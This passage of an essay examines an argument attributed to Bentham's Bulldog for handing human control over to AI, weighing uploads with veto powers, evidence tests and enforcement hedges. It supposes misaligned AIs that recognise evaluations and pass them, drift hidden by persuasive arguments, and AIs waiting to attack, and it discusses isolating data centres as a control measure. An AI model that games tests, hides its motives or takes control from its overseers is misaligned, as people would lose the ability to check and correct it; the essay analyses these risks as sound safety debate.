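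AIs could be more virtuous than people. Evolution shaped humans without regard to morality, whereas developers can try to make an AI compassionate and honest. AIs should also become much better at difficult decisions, such as how to divide the resources of space, and could make them quickly enough to keep up with the changes superintelligence brings. Bentham's Bulldog adds that almost every past society accepted some terrible practice, so it would be suspicious if ours were an exception.

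A serious objection to giving uploads a veto is that they might mistake a justified change for drift. For example, if the AI proposed ending a kind of farming because of the suffering it causes, uploads who all grew up eating what those farms produce might sincerely see the proposal as evidence of drift and block it. Regularly resetting the uploads to a saved state would make this worse, because they could never outgrow the opinions they had on the day of the scan.

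Bentham's Bulldog also considers a hybrid, in which people stay in charge and consult AI. A human working with a chess program could once beat a stronger program, and the essay supports a similar period for important decisions. But once AI is much better than people, giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, since the AI would usually be right when the two disagreed.

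People would also tend to reject the advice they most needed, because they have already made the moral changes they found easy. Bentham's Bulldog expects them to ignore an AI that told them to take the suffering of wild animals or digital minds much more seriously. Finally, waiting for humans could make decisions too slow. Uploads would reduce the delay but would be as likely as other humans to reject unwelcome moral advice.

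Handoff may conflict with people's right to govern themselves. The essay compares it to representative democracy, in which voters already let others decide for them, but voters can remove their representatives at the next election. Handoff might come about gradually if governments gave political rights to digital minds, who would soon outnumber everyone else. As a compromise, humans could keep the solar system and a large share of resources while AIs decided what to do with distant space. Humans would need some way to enforce this compromise after they had become much weaker than the AIs.

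Altman opposes handing control to AI altogether. In a November 2026 interview, he called it a "terrible idea" and warned that it could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

The chess comparison works only if everyone trusts the champion to play to win. If someone might have bribed Carlsen to lose, spectators would want a check on his moves, though a beginner would struggle to tell a bribed move from a brilliant one. A bad move also loses at most one game. If the AI were right in 95 per cent of its disagreements with the uploads, a veto would block 19 good decisions for every bad one. It would be worth having only if the average bad decision did more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a good one. That seems plausible for a decision to give the AI control of all the power stations, but not for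 most farming policies.

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that giving a misaligned AI control would be extremely bad, and sets strict conditions for handing over control. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, such as friendly behaviour in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or research that reveals their motives. The AIs should also have stable preferences, be good at philosophy, be unwilling to lock in their present values, and have made good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. People could then hand over more control as the evidence improved.

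But even strong evidence can mislead. Suppose one AI in five is misaligned, and 95 per cent of aligned AIs and 10 per cent of misaligned ones pass all the tests. An AI that passes then has a 2.6 per cent chance of being misaligned. If misaligned AIs can recognise the tests and 60 per cent of them pass, that chance rises to almost 14 per cent, but the testers would see the same results in both cases.

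Bentham's Bulldog expects that within 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. No safeguard could help people who learned of a failure only by dying, and surviving for 500 years would not show that alignment was solved. An AI that had behaved well for that long could still drift in the next century, or could be waiting for a better moment to attack.

An AI that changes its values through reflection would also make drift harder to detect. A guard who compared it with the version that passed the original tests would expect differences, and would have to judge whether good arguments had caused them. A much more capable AI could probably argue persuasively for its new values whether they came from good arguments or from drift.

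The essay does leave room for a hedge. If handoff happens early, Bentham's Bulldog would like humans to be able to take back control through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention. But an AI that had gone wrong could ignore the law unless someone could enforce it. Uploads could enforce it without having a veto over ordinary policy. They might keep the power to force a delay and a public vote, and to isolate the AI's data centres if it ignored the result. This would give them fewer chances to protect human prejudices, though people could still vote for a terrible policy.

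### What do uploads add?

Other AIs can keep up with a superintelligence, but they may have learned from the same data and graders as it did. Biological humans got their values differently, but they are too slow for some emergencies. Uploads could combine human values with speeds closer to the AI's, which no other safeguard does. A stored upload could also answer new questions about what people wanted before the handoff, which an archive of speeches and opinion polls could do only roughly.

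This advantage matters in fairly few situations, because the AI has to fail in a way that the other AIs miss and humans are too slow to stop, but that uploads can still recognise. Suppose the AI has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the other AIs miss half of its failures, 60 per cent of the missed failures are too fast for humans, and uploads stop 20 per cent of those. Uploads would then prevent a disaster 0.3 per cent of the time. That figure would be lower if mechanical delays gave humans time to act, or if the AI built the uploads.
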